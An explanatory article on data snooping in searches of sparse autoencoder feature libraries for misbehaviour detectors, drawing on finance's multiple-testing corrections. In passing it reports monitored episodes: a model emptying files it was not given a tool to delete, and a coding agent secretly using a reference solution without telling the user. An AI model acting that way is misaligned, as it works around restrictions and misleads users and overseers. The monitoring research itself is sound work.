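# Data snooping when searching feature libraries for misbehaviour detectors

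## Feature libraries, misbehaviour detectors and data snooping

Data snooping is using the same data to choose among many candidates and to judge the one chosen. Finance researchers have worried about it for decades, because anyone who tries hundreds of trading rules on the same market history will find some that did well by luck. A version of the problem now arises in AI safety. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, has produced tools that split a language model's internal activity into a very large number of parts called features, many with a short label such as "security bypass". A safety team that wants an alarm for misbehaviour can collect transcripts, which are full records of what a model read, wrote and did in one session, and search for the feature that best separates the bad ones from the harmless ones. That feature's score will be partly due to luck,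 and the team has to decide how much of it to believe.

### From internal activity to a feature library

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that later layers use. Many interpretability researchers suppose that the network represents a concept as a direction in the space of possible activations, and fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions almost at right angles to each other. If so, each activation is a sum of a few concept directions, and the task is to find those directions.

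A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that does this. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, described the method as they applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature i:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features, each strength multiplying that feature's own direction dᵢ:

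x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all the e's, d's and b's to make the following quantity small, averaged over a great many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The λ term penalises feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero and leaves only a few active on any token. Neither term refers to deception or any other concept. The SAE learns whatever directions help it rebuild activations while keeping feature strengths low, and people work out afterwards what the directions correspond to.

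The result is a feature library, the full set of features available for one model. Templeton and colleagues built libraries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Over a sample of ten million tokens, roughly 2% of the features in the smallest library and 65% in the largest were never active. A search cannot select a feature that is never active, so the largest library has only about 12 million real candidates.

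Features are labelled last, when a person or, more often, a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description of what they share. Templeton and colleagues checked four such descriptions by having Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well the text matched the description for roughly 1,000 activations of each feature. Strong activations matched well, but weak ones matched less closely. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. They had picked the four features for being easy to interpret, so the result does not carry over to a typical feature. They also found it harder to measure sensitivity, meaning how reliably a feature activates when its concept is present. This matters for a misbehaviour detector because a feature can match its label every time it activates and still miss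 most cases. The same library held features for lying and power-seeking, but Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into their existence, because a model can represent lying without itself lying.

### From a feature to a detector

A detector is a rule that flags a transcript when one feature, or a small set of them, exceeds a threshold. The SAE gives a feature's strength at every token, but the detector makes one decision per transcript, so the builder has to pool the token scores into a single number. Taking the maximum will catch a brief lapse in a long session, but the maximum tends to rise with length because a longer transcript has more chances of a stray high value. Taking the mean avoids this problem but may dilute a brief lapse until it is undetectable. The builder then picks the threshold.

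Suppose a detector gives pooled scores of 9, 7, 6 and 2 to four transcripts with misbehaviour, and 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1 to five harmless ones. With a threshold of 5.5, the detector flags three of the four transcripts with misbehaviour, so its recall, the share of misbehaving transcripts it flags, is 75%. It also flags the harmless transcript that scored 8, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless transcripts it flags, is 20%. Raising the threshold to 8.5 removes the false positive but cuts recall to 25%.

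AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking without a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad transcript scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The four bad and five harmless transcripts here form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The bad transcript with score 9 scores above all five harmless ones, those with 7 and 6 score above four each, and the one with 2 scores above only the harmless one with 1. The bad transcript therefore scores higher in 14 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. A detector with a respectable AUROC can still be useless at any threshold a company could accept, because real traffic is overwhelmingly harmless and even a small false positive rate produces more false alarms than reviewers can handle.

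### The search behind Claude Mythos Preview

The best public description of such a search at a leading developer is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April. A system card is the report on capabilities and safety that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic wanted to watch for misbehaviour during post-training, the stage after initial training on text when the developer shapes the model's conduct, largely by rewarding it on tasks. It trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, then proceeded as follows.

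1. Anthropic drew up a list of concepts in advance. The list included reward hacking (earning the reward by a route the designers did not intend), unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness (internal signs that the model treats its situation as a test) and distress.
2. An automated pipeline wrote contrastive pairs for these concepts, and Anthropic used the pairs to find the matching features. In a contrastive pair, one text involves the concept and its partner, otherwise similar, does not. A feature that is active on one side and inactive on the other is a candidate.
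3. Staff added "notable features" that they had come across while reading individual transcripts in other alignment investigations.
4. At intervals Anthropic sampled transcripts from post-training, took each feature's maximum activation over the transcript, and flagged the transcript if that maximum fell in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set, a reference collection of transcripts.
5. A pipeline built on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. Anthropic dropped clusters in which a feature had activated for a dull reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a fictional character who deceives.
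6. The pipeline filtered what remained for notable or concerning behaviour, and people reviewed the worst of it.

In one of the resulting episodes, the model had to make a code change that involved deleting files, but a bug in the training scenario left it without a tool for deleting them. It emptied the files instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated while it was considering this workaround. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represents as moral ones. Classifying the episode as misbehaviour or not is a judgement call, and building a benchmark for detectors requires hundreds of such judgements. Anthropic also ran steering experiments on the separate question of whether such features help to cause the behaviour.

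The 99th-percentile rule sets how often each feature raises a flag, but it doesn't determine how many of those flags are correct. If the calibration set is mostly harmless and resembles the transcripts under review, each feature has a false positive rate of about 1%. The combined rate rises as more features are run, and with 50 independent features, about 39% of harmless transcripts would cross at least one threshold (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Real features overlap, so the true figure for 50 would be lower. Anthropic did not publish how many features it ran, how large the library was, or what share of flags survived the clustering. Recall is also unknown, because Anthropic does not report reviewing a sample of the transcripts that no feature flagged.

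Anthropic named some features in advance and added others after looking at the data, but the published account doesn't say which feature belongs to which group. "Security bypass", a label from another flagged episode, would fit under unsafe behaviour. "Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" might fall under distress, or might be one of the additions. How a feature was chosen affects whether a flag is evidence that it works. If researchers chose it using contrastive pairs, the training transcripts are fresh data, and a hit there is some evidence that the feature works. If they chose it because it was active in a troubling transcript, that transcript can't count as a success for the feature, and neither can similar transcripts from the same batch that helped suggest the choice. Anthropic does not discuss this point, but it follows from the order of the steps.

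The pipeline was a way to find transcripts worth reading. Anthropic presented the episodes as case studies and as evidence that this kind of monitoring "can be a useful tool", and claimed no AUROC or detection rate. A badly chosen feature in such a system mostly wastes a reviewer's time, but it becomes a bigger problem if a team relies on the score without a reviewer.

### How the practice changed during 2026

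Anthropic kept the pipeline for its next releases. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a commentary on the card for Claude Opus 4.7 that appeared on 16 April, describes the same procedure, with pairs, a percentile threshold and manual review. It also argues, plausibly, that readers examine an experimental tool's output carefully but tend to take a routine tool's output at face value, and that this tool had gone from experimental to routine in nine days.

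Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, lists the same prespecified concepts but omits the sentence about adding features after reading transcripts. Anthropic may have dropped the step or only shortened the description. It also piloted the reverse procedure, in which an investigator built on Claude received a transcript already under suspicion and a tool for searching every feature active anywhere in it. The investigator looked for places where internal activity did not fit the model's stated reasoning. In one case the model described an image that nobody had attached, and a "missing attachment" feature was active at the time. The example is persuasive, but the investigator can choose from the many features active across a long transcript and pick the one whose label best fits the story. The method is therefore good for generating hypotheses but poor for confirming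 them on the same transcript.

By June Anthropic had moved its monitoring to probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of a model's internal activity, without a feature library. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes probes for prespecified concerns such as dishonesty, reward hacking and various emotions. Anthropic ran them on every transcript during most of post-training, whereas its earlier pipeline had checked only a sample. A probe for "feeling bored" unexpectedly flagged a transcript in which a coding agent had found the reference solution in the project's history and used it without telling the user. Anthropic reported this only as a surprise. If a team then adopted the boredom probe as a cheating detector and cited the same transcript as evidence that it works, that would be data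 snooping.

The investigator stayed in use, but mainly with a natural language autoencoder, which translates an activation into a short description in ordinary words and can hallucinate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, describes the investigator reading transcripts that behavioural monitoring has already flagged, and mentions no search through SAE features. The practice keeps changing, but the same statistical problem arises whenever someone picks by score from a large pool, whether of SAE features, probes or written descriptions.

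### Data snooping and the parallel in finance

In a simpler case than Anthropic's, a team has 200 labelled transcripts, half of them bad. It computes the AUROC of every feature in a library of one million, finds that the best reaches 0.93, and reports 0.93 as the detector's quality. The team has used the same transcripts to choose the feature and to grade it. Every combination of feature, layer, pooling rule and threshold that the team tries counts as a trial. If it searches a library of this size for each of three layers, with two ways of pooling, it runs six million trials. Different thresholds don't add to the count for AUROC, which doesn't use one, but they do if the team reports recall or false positive rate. Some of the 0.93 is luck, and the lucky part grows with the number of trials and shrinks with the number of transcripts.

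Finance has a longer record of this kind of search. A factor is a measurable trait of companies said to predict which stocks will earn more, such as the size of the firm or the ratio of its share price to its earnings. To test one, a researcher runs a backtest, which applies a trading rule to past data as if someone had followed it at the time. The rule might be to buy the highest-ranked stocks on that trait each month and sell short the lowest-ranked, and the researcher records the difference in return. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, catalogued 316 factors from 313 papers, including one based on companies' political campaign contributions.

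Two numbers usually summarise a backtest. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average excess return divided by its volatility, or reward per unit of risk. The t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and larger values are harder to explain by chance. Suppose a strategy earned an average of 0.6% a month over 20 years, with a standard deviation of 4%. Its yearly Sharpe ratio is (0.6 × 12) / (4 × √12), or about 0.52. The standard error of the monthly average is 4 / √240, or about 0.26, which gives a t-statistic of about 2.3. For a simple strategy like this, the t-statistic equals the yearly Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. By the old convention, a t-statistic above 2.0 counted as a discovery. That is reasonable for one factor tested once, but about one in twenty worthless factors will have a t-statistic above 2.0 or below −2.0. Harvey and colleagues argue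 that the convention makes no sense after hundreds of attempts.

| Finance | Detector search | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Factor | Feature | The candidate |
| Stock return | Label: misbehaviour or not | What the candidate should predict |
| Backtest | Benchmark score | The test on data already in hand |

These pairings are an analogy, since Harvey and colleagues do not write about detectors and Anthropic does not refer to finance when describing its pipelines. Harvey and colleagues also hold that a factor derived from a theory should face a lower statistical hurdle than one found by a purely empirical search. Similarly, it seems reasonable to set a lower hurdle for a feature that matches a concept named in advance than for one that merely came top of a ranking. The case for doing so is weaker than it looks if dozens of features match the concept and the team keeps the best scorer.

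The analogy with finance fails in two ways, both to the advantage of detectors. First, a feature library is usually built without the labels. The SAE was trained to reconstruct activations, with no information about which transcripts were bad, whereas a researcher who proposes a new factor has lived through, and probably studied, the market history used to test it. Second, the number of features is known. In finance, as Harvey and colleagues point out, nobody can observe how many factors researchers tried and never published. A safety team can look up the size of its library, although it still has to log the layers, pooling rules and thresholds it tried. Even when a library is built without the labels, a search through it can still find a feature that matches them by chance.

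The other difference is the supply of new data. Harvey and colleagues call out-of-sample testing the cleanest way to rule out spurious factors "when feasible", but in finance it mostly means waiting for new data, often for years. Holding back part of the historical record is a weak substitute, because researchers can already see all of it. A safety team can run the model on new tasks and, within a day, have thousands of transcripts that were not used to choose the detector. Somebody still has to label them, real misbehaviour may be rare among them, and transcripts made to order may differ in kind from those the detector will be used on.

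## How the best of many features looks good by chance

The team in the example found a feature with an AUROC of 0.93 on 200 transcripts. To judge that score, the team has to work out what the best of a million features would have scored if none were related to misbehaviour. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) identifies multiple testing as the critical weakness of picking features by their correlation with labels. A short calculation gives the size of the problem, which depends more on the number of examples than on the number of features.

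### The score of one useless feature

Call a feature useless if its score has no connection with the label. Its true AUROC is 0.5, but on a limited set of transcripts it will score somewhat higher or lower. Statisticians call the number of pairs in which the bad transcript scores higher the Mann–Whitney U. With n₁ bad and n₀ harmless transcripts, Dowding and Haufe (2017), in *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics*, give its behaviour when there is no association:

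mean of U = n₁n₀ / 2

variance of U = n₁n₀(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / 12

Dividing U by n₁n₀ turns it into an AUROC with a mean of 0.5 and

standard deviation = √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀))

For 100 bad and 100 harmless transcripts, the standard deviation is √(201 / 120,000), or about 0.041. One useless feature, tested once, will therefore score between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time. The 200 transcripts form 10,000 pairs, and the share of heads in 10,000 independent coin tosses would have a standard deviation of only 0.005. The standard deviation here is eight times larger because each transcript takes part in 100 pairs, so one odd transcript moves all of them together. The size of the rarer class also limits how small the standard deviation can get. With 20 bad transcripts, it cannot fall below about 0.065 however many harmless ones the team adds.

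### The best of many useless features

The chance that a normally distributed score lands more than z standard deviations above its mean shrinks roughly as e^(−z²/2). Among N independent scores, about one will get that far when N × e^(−z²/2) = 1, which gives z = √(2 ln N). For a library of 32,768 features that is 4.56. The rule of thumb shows how slowly the maximum grows, but it overshoots. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, treat it as an upper bound and give a closer approximation:

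expected maximum ≈ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

Here γ is about 0.577, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For N = 32,768 the formula gives 4.14, so the best useless feature has an expected AUROC of 0.5 + 4.14 × 0.041, or about 0.67. That is an average over many searches, and in one search out of twenty the best useless feature would exceed 0.69. Bailey and colleagues derived the formula for Sharpe ratios and wrote that their method suits any performance measure. They did not apply it to AUROC, but it requires only that the scores be independent and roughly normal.

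Three approximations stand behind the 0.67, and all three make it too high.

- The formula assumes independent features. Real features overlap, since several may respond to similar text, so a library of 32,768 contains fewer than 32,768 separate chances to be lucky.
- It assumes normal tails. AUROC cannot go above 1, and its tails are shorter than the normal curve's. With 100 examples of each kind the difference is negligible, but with 20 it is visible.
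- It assumes no ties. Most features are zero on most text, and a feature that is active in only 20 of the 200 transcripts cannot score above 0.60 even if all 20 are bad. Taking the maximum over a long transcript leaves fewer zeros, so ties matter less there.

For the library of one million features, the expected maximum is 4.87 standard deviations above 0.5, or an AUROC of about 0.70. The team's 0.93 is more than ten standard deviations above 0.5, which no library of feasible size would produce by chance, provided the 200 transcripts are independent.

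Few teams would be tempted by an AUROC of 0.67, but a chance result can look more convincing at a strict threshold. Suppose the team allows at most one false alarm among its 100 harmless transcripts and picks the feature that catches the most bad ones. A typical useless feature will catch about 2 of the 100 bad transcripts. The best of 32,768 useless features will catch about 17, and a team could mistake 17% recall at a 1% false positive rate for a modest but real detector.

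### What counts as a trial

If a team searches a library of 32,768 features at each of four layers, tries three pooling rules, and lets either a high or a low score flag a transcript, it runs 32,768 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 786,432 trials. Trials the team discarded after a glance also count, as do those of a colleague who searched the same transcripts last month.

*VFUSE* (2026) searched for features linked to virulence in models that work with protein structures, and reported that it was testing 12,288 features at once. It computed one AUROC per feature, always from the mean activation. It also compared several layers and named the best, which is a further choice, but a small one compared with choosing among 12,288 features.

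The 24-fold larger search raises the expected maximum from 4.14 to 4.82 standard deviations, and the best useless AUROC from 0.67 to about 0.70. The true effect is smaller still, because the mean and the maximum of the same feature tend to rise and fall together. A rough count is therefore good enough. The number of examples makes far more difference, as the normal approximation shows:

| Examples of each kind | Best useless AUROC, 32,768 trials | Best useless AUROC, 786,432 trials |
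|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The top row is somewhat too high, and correcting for the shorter tails lowers it to about 0.86 and 0.91. Even so, a team with 20 examples of each kind should expect its best score to look good to many people by chance alone. With 100 examples of each kind, the team would need more than a billion billion trials to reach 0.86 by chance.

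When positive examples are scarce, performance estimates are imprecise even without a search over features. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of a classifier with a measured recall of 0.88 on 30 positive cases, where a suitable 95% interval runs from 0.72 to 0.96.

### A thousand transcripts can be worth 39

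All these figures treat transcripts as independent, and they often are not. A team can easily produce 1,000 transcripts by running a model 50 times on each of 20 scenarios. Runs of one scenario share a task, a set of files and a vocabulary, so a feature that responds to any of these will score them alike. The standard correction divides the number of transcripts by a "design effect":

effective sample size = n / (1 + ρ(B − 1))

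B is the number of transcripts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between scores within a scenario. With B = 50 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 25.5, so the 1,000 transcripts provide as much information as about 39 independent ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) makes this correction for safety benchmarks whose prompts come from shared templates. Anglin made it for classifiers tested on several texts by the same person, and found that confidence intervals calculated by formula were accurate only after the degrees of freedom were also adjusted. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which scores within a cluster agree perfectly and the cluster counts as one observation.

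The correction is exact for averages such as recall but only a rough guide for AUROC. With the correction, the team belongs roughly in the top row of the table. A team that counted 1,000 transcripts would expect the best useless feature to reach an AUROC of 0.58, but it could well reach 0.86.

The severity of this problem depends on how the labels are distributed across scenarios. If every scenario produces both bad and harmless runs, a feature that tracks the scenario's subject is high on both and can't separate them. But if some scenarios are entirely bad and the rest entirely harmless, the feature can separate them perfectly for reasons unrelated to misbehaviour. Suppose there are ten scenarios of each kind, and each feature's score depends only on the scenario. A useless feature then has a 1 in 184,756 chance of ranking all ten bad scenarios above all ten harmless ones, so a search with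 786,432 independent trials would find about four perfect detectors by chance. Real features vary somewhat within a scenario, which makes perfect separation rarer, but the search favours the features that vary least, because their measured performance varies most by chance.

The 0.93 in the opening example is strong evidence if the 200 transcripts came from 200 unrelated tasks, but weak evidence if they came from 20. *VFUSE* had a similar problem with families of related proteins. Its best probe had an AUROC of 0.877 with a random split of the proteins and 0.817 with a split by cluster, though the second figure has an uncertainty of 0.10.

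### The winner's curse

Some features do carry signal, and searching inflates their scores too. A measured AUROC is the true AUROC plus an error, and the top-scoring feature is likely to have a positive error. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, call this the winner's curse, a term they borrow from medicine, where a scientist who makes a discovery in a small study tends to overestimate the effect.

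Suppose 100 independent features all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and the team has 100 examples of each kind. Dowding and Haufe's formula for features with signal gives a standard deviation of about 0.031. The expected maximum of 100 draws is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top feature will score around 0.88. It is a real detector, but its score overstates its true AUROC by about 0.08. The team may also have missed a better one. If the library also held a single feature with a true AUROC of 0.85, that feature would come top only about one time in five, because at least one of the 100 weaker features would usually score higher by chance.

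The winning feature's score is only slightly inflated when that feature is far better than the rest, because luck then has little effect on which one wins. The inflation is greatest when many candidates are about equally good, which seems likely in a large library where several features cover the same concept. However, overlapping features share some of their errors, which reduces the inflation.

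Passing a threshold is also uninformative for features that were selected because they ranked highest. For *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers trained SAEs on two small language models and kept the 150 top-ranked features in each of four set-ups. Between 605 and 1,453 features cleared the threshold in each set-up, so the top 150 were bound to clear it. The researchers call this a property of their pipeline, do not report it as a result, and judge the chosen features on separate text.

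### Demonstrations from finance

Finance researchers have made the same point with simulated data. In his talk *Lucky Factors*, Harvey (2015) showed 200 random return series with a true average of zero and a volatility of 15%. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a t-statistic of 2.91, well above the old threshold of 2.0. That t-statistic is ordinary for the best of 200 series, for which the formula gives about 2.8.

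Harvey then combined the ten best series with equal weights, and the t-statistic rose to 4.5. Averaging cancels much of the volatility, which differs from series to series, but keeps the chance gains for which Harvey had selected all ten. Combining features in a detector can inflate its score in the same way. With 100 examples of each kind, the average of the ten best out of 32,768 useless features would have an AUROC of about 0.88 on the transcripts used to choose them, against 0.67 for the best one alone. This again assumes independent features, and overlapping ones would gain less. A team therefore cannot take a jump in score from adding features as a sign that those features detect misbehaviour.

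Bailey and colleagues showed that testing only a few worthless strategies can produce one that looks good by chance. The yearly Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy, measured over y years, has a standard deviation of about 1/√y, which is 0.71 for two years. The expected maximum of seven independent trials is about 1.39 standard deviations, so the best of seven worthless strategies has an expected two-year Sharpe ratio of about 1. Harvey and Liu restate this as "more than 1.0", but the formula gives 0.98. With five years of data, 45 trials are enough to bring the expected best ratio to about 1.

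Seven trials are enough to find a Sharpe ratio of 1 by chance because two years of returns contain little information. Over two years, a Sharpe ratio of 1 is only 1.4 standard deviations above zero, while an AUROC of 0.9 on 200 independent transcripts is almost ten standard deviations above 0.5. A safety team with many independent transcripts is therefore much less likely than an investor to be misled by chance, but it loses most of that advantage if its transcripts come from a few scenarios.

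Bailey and colleagues also ran a search on a random walk of 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth. They tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test, which assumed a single trial, put the chance that its true value was below zero at less than 1%. The best of only about 100 independent strategies would reach 1.27 over four years by chance, but most of the 8,800 rules were near copies of one another. One simulated price history is not enough to establish how many independent trials the 8,800 were equivalent to, but it suggests that a raw count of similar trials can greatly overstate that number.

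### Choices that nobody counts

A team can log its layers and pooling rules, but it rarely logs other decisions, such as dropping transcripts that end early or relabelling borderline cases like the episode in which Claude Mythos Preview emptied files it could not delete. Researchers call these decisions forking paths because each could have gone another way and led to a different result. Each decision may be reasonable, but it becomes a problem when the team makes it after seeing which version scores better. Harvey and Liu calculate that ten independent tests of worthless strategies have a 40% chance of producing at least one result significant at the 5% level, and a team can easily try ten informal variations in an afternoon.

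In *Forking paths in financial economics*, Coqueret (2024) measured the effect by running every combination of many such choices. In a study of the equity premium, the extra return on stocks over safe assets, each additional choice widened the average range of t-statistics by at least 30%. Pure chance would widen it much more slowly. A choice with two options doubles the number of trials, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 independent trials raises the expected maximum by only 6%.

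This is probably because some choices alter what the study measures. Coqueret found that changing the estimation method had very little effect on the coefficients, but splitting the data into two periods changed them substantially. In a separate study of anomalies, Coqueret found that the t-statistic needed for significance was 4.5 with the usual resampling, and at least 8.2 when the forking paths replaced the resampled data. Coqueret accepts that such a high threshold will also reject some real effects.

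These percentages describe stock returns and give no estimate for detectors, but the distinction between kinds of choice seems to apply to detectors too. Trying another pooling rule adds one more chance of a high score by luck, which the formula for the maximum covers. Removing the borderline cases makes the task easier, so the score can rise by far more than any count of trials would suggest. The practical remedy is to write the choices down. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* records, for instance, that ranking features by how often they were active had only turned up features whose top token was "the", and that the definition of a feature's concept changed between runs.

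### A two-deviation rule for reward hacking

AI researchers sometimes replace a ranking with a fixed cut. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, looked for features behind reward hacking in models trained on human preferences. They compared a model's answers before and after that training and built a network that reconstructs the reward the model had apparently learned to pursue. They then trained an SAE on this network's internal activity. Because the network's last step is linear, the reward for an answer is a sum of contributions, one from each active feature. For every feature they computed

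H = (average contribution on hacked examples − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the contribution over the general data. They flagged a feature if H exceeded 2.0 and its average contribution on hacked examples was positive. This produced 22 features for a bias towards long answers and 19 for excessive caution.

A cut at two standard deviations lets far fewer features through by chance here than under the old convention in finance, because σ is the spread of single examples, while the quantity being compared is an average over many. Beigi and colleagues put the size of the hacked set at roughly 100 to 500 examples. The standard error of an average over 100 examples is σ/10, so the cut lies 20 standard errors above the mean, and with 500 examples it lies about 45 above. If the hacked examples were a random sample of the general data, essentially no feature with a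 well-behaved distribution would pass. Under the finance convention, about 2.3% of useless features would pass, or some 745 in a library of 32,768.

Very rare features are an exception. If a feature is active on fewer than about 1 in 40,000 examples, its σ is so small that a single activation among 100 hacked examples can put it above the cut. Each such feature has at most about a 1 in 400 chance of this happening, but a large library may contain thousands of them. When training the SAE, Beigi and colleagues penalised features that were hardly ever active, which should reduce the number of very rare features.

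Their statistical check is weaker than the rule it supports. They drew 1,000 random sets of general examples, each as large as the hacked set. A feature's p-value was the share of these sets in which its H was at least as high as the observed one. They then applied a standard correction for the number of features. If no random set reaches the observed value, the p-value is zero and stays zero after any correction. A useless feature has about a 1 in 1,001 chance of beating all 1,000 sets, so a library of 32,768 would contain about 33 that do so by chance. Requiring a positive contribution would remove some of them, and the cut at 2.0 would remove nearly all. However, the appendix that describes this test defines the final selection by significance and a positive contribution, without mentioning the cut.

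More random sets would fix the zeros, but they would still come from the general data, while the hacked examples all come from one kind of failure and may share subjects and phrasing. A feature that responds to a subject common to the hacked prompts could therefore pass both the cut and the permutation test even if it has nothing to do with hacking.

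## Discounting a score for the number of features tried

In the 2016 published version of their paper, Harvey, Liu and Zhu responded to the 316 factors by proposing that a new factor should need a t-statistic above 3.0, instead of the old 2.0. A worthless factor tested once has about a 1 in 370 chance of passing the new threshold in either direction, compared with 1 in 20 for the old one. The 3.0 is a round number, and the calculations behind it give thresholds from 2.78 to 4.01, depending on the kind of error being limited and the assumed number of unpublished factors. Other finance researchers dispute the threshold, but it comes from standard statistical corrections that a safety team can apply to features.

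### Two error rates and three corrections

Each feature in a search has a p-value, the chance that a useless feature would score at least as well. The team declares the features with the smallest p-values to be findings. The family-wise error rate is the probability that at least one finding is false. The false discovery rate is the expected share of findings that are false, counted as zero if there are no findings. Harvey and colleagues give the example of 700 factors tried and 100 published, of which 50 are worthless. One worthless factor is enough for a family-wise error and the other 49 don't change that, but the share of false findings is 50%.

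Harvey and Liu think the family-wise rate suits a space mission, where one failed part is a catastrophe, and that investors can accept a limit on the false share. For detectors, the choice depends on how the features will be used. The family-wise rate suits a team that will deploy only the best feature, because the team needs to know whether that feature is false. A limit on the false share is enough for a team shortlisting 50 features for closer study, since it can tolerate a few false ones.

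Harvey and Liu work through three corrections on six p-values. Five of the six would pass at the 5% level if tested singly.

| Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0050 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0090 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0128 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0135 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0450 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| 0.0600 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
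| **Number passing at 5%** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

Bonferroni's correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests M, here six. Each useless feature then has a 0.05/M chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of M useless features passes (the family-wise rate) is at most 0.05, however much the features overlap.

Holm's correction also limits the family-wise rate but is less strict. It sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by 6, the next by 5, and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is below the one before it to match. The second p-value becomes 5 × 0.009 = 0.045 and passes. The third becomes 4 × 0.0128 = 0.0512 and fails. Holm and Bonferroni give the same adjusted p-value for the top feature in a library.

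The Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli correction (BHY) limits the false discovery rate. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with

k × 0.05 / (M × c(M)), where c(M) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M

The procedure finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is within its limit, and accepts that p-value and all smaller ones. With six tests, c(M) is 2.45, so the fourth limit is 0.0136, and the fourth p-value, 0.0135, is just within it. The smallest p-value, 0.005, is above its own limit of 0.0034 and is accepted only because the fourth is.

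A team that programs BHY should use these limits rather than Harvey and Liu's formula for adjusted p-values, which produced the last column of the table. The formula leaves the largest p-value unchanged, so if every p-value on a list is already below 0.05, it accepts them all. This causes no problem for the six values here, but Harvey, Liu and Zhu give an example with ten p-values below 0.05, and the limits accept only six of them. The error would matter to a team that applied the correction only to a shortlist of its best features. A team should not do that anyway, because M has to count everything searched.

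BHY is stricter than Bonferroni when few features pass. For a library of 32,768 features, c(M) is about 11, so a lone strong feature must meet a limit 11 times stricter than Bonferroni's. BHY becomes more lenient only when more than about 11 features pass. An earlier version by Benjamini and Hochberg sets c(M) to 1, which removes this penalty but is valid only if the tests are independent or positively dependent. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) used the earlier version to select SAE features for each of its tasks.

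For the 316 factors, Bonferroni gives a t-statistic hurdle of 3.78 and Holm gives 3.64. BHY gives 3.39 at a 1% false discovery rate and 2.78 at 5%. Harvey and colleagues estimated that 71% of all factors tried were never published, which raises the four hurdles to 4.01, 3.96, 3.68 and 3.18. They also compared a few famous factors with the hurdles at the time of publication. Momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, cleared all of them, while company size cleared none. A safety team that has logged its own trials can skip the estimate of hidden ones.

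### The haircut on a Sharpe ratio

A hurdle gives only a pass or a fail, but investors usually want a number, and by custom they have halved a backtest's Sharpe ratio. Harvey and Liu replace this rule of thumb with a calculation. Their example is a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 240 months, picked as the best of 200 independent trials.

1. Convert the Sharpe ratio to a t-statistic by multiplying by the square root of the number of years: 0.75 × √20 = 3.35.
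2. Find the p-value for a single test, which is 0.0008.
3. Adjust it for the number of trials. The chance that at least one of 200 worthless strategies does this well is 1 − (1 − 0.0008)²⁰⁰, or about 0.15.
4. Find the t-statistic that would have a p-value of 0.15 in a single test, which is 1.44.
5. Convert back: 1.44 / √20 = 0.32.

The haircut is (0.75 − 0.32) / 0.75, or nearly 60%. Step 3 uses the exact formula for independent trials, which is close to Bonferroni's when the p-value is small. When trials are not independent, Harvey and Liu replace the exact formula with one of the three corrections.

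A 50% haircut is wrong for most strategies. In Harvey and Liu's calculations, the haircut is almost always above 50% for yearly Sharpe ratios below 0.4 and at most 25% for ratios above 1.0. Under a normal distribution, the p-value of a score z standard deviations above zero shrinks roughly as e^(−z²/2), so multiplying it by N takes about 2 ln N off z². This amount is the same for every strategy, so it removes most of a small z² but only a small fraction of a large one.

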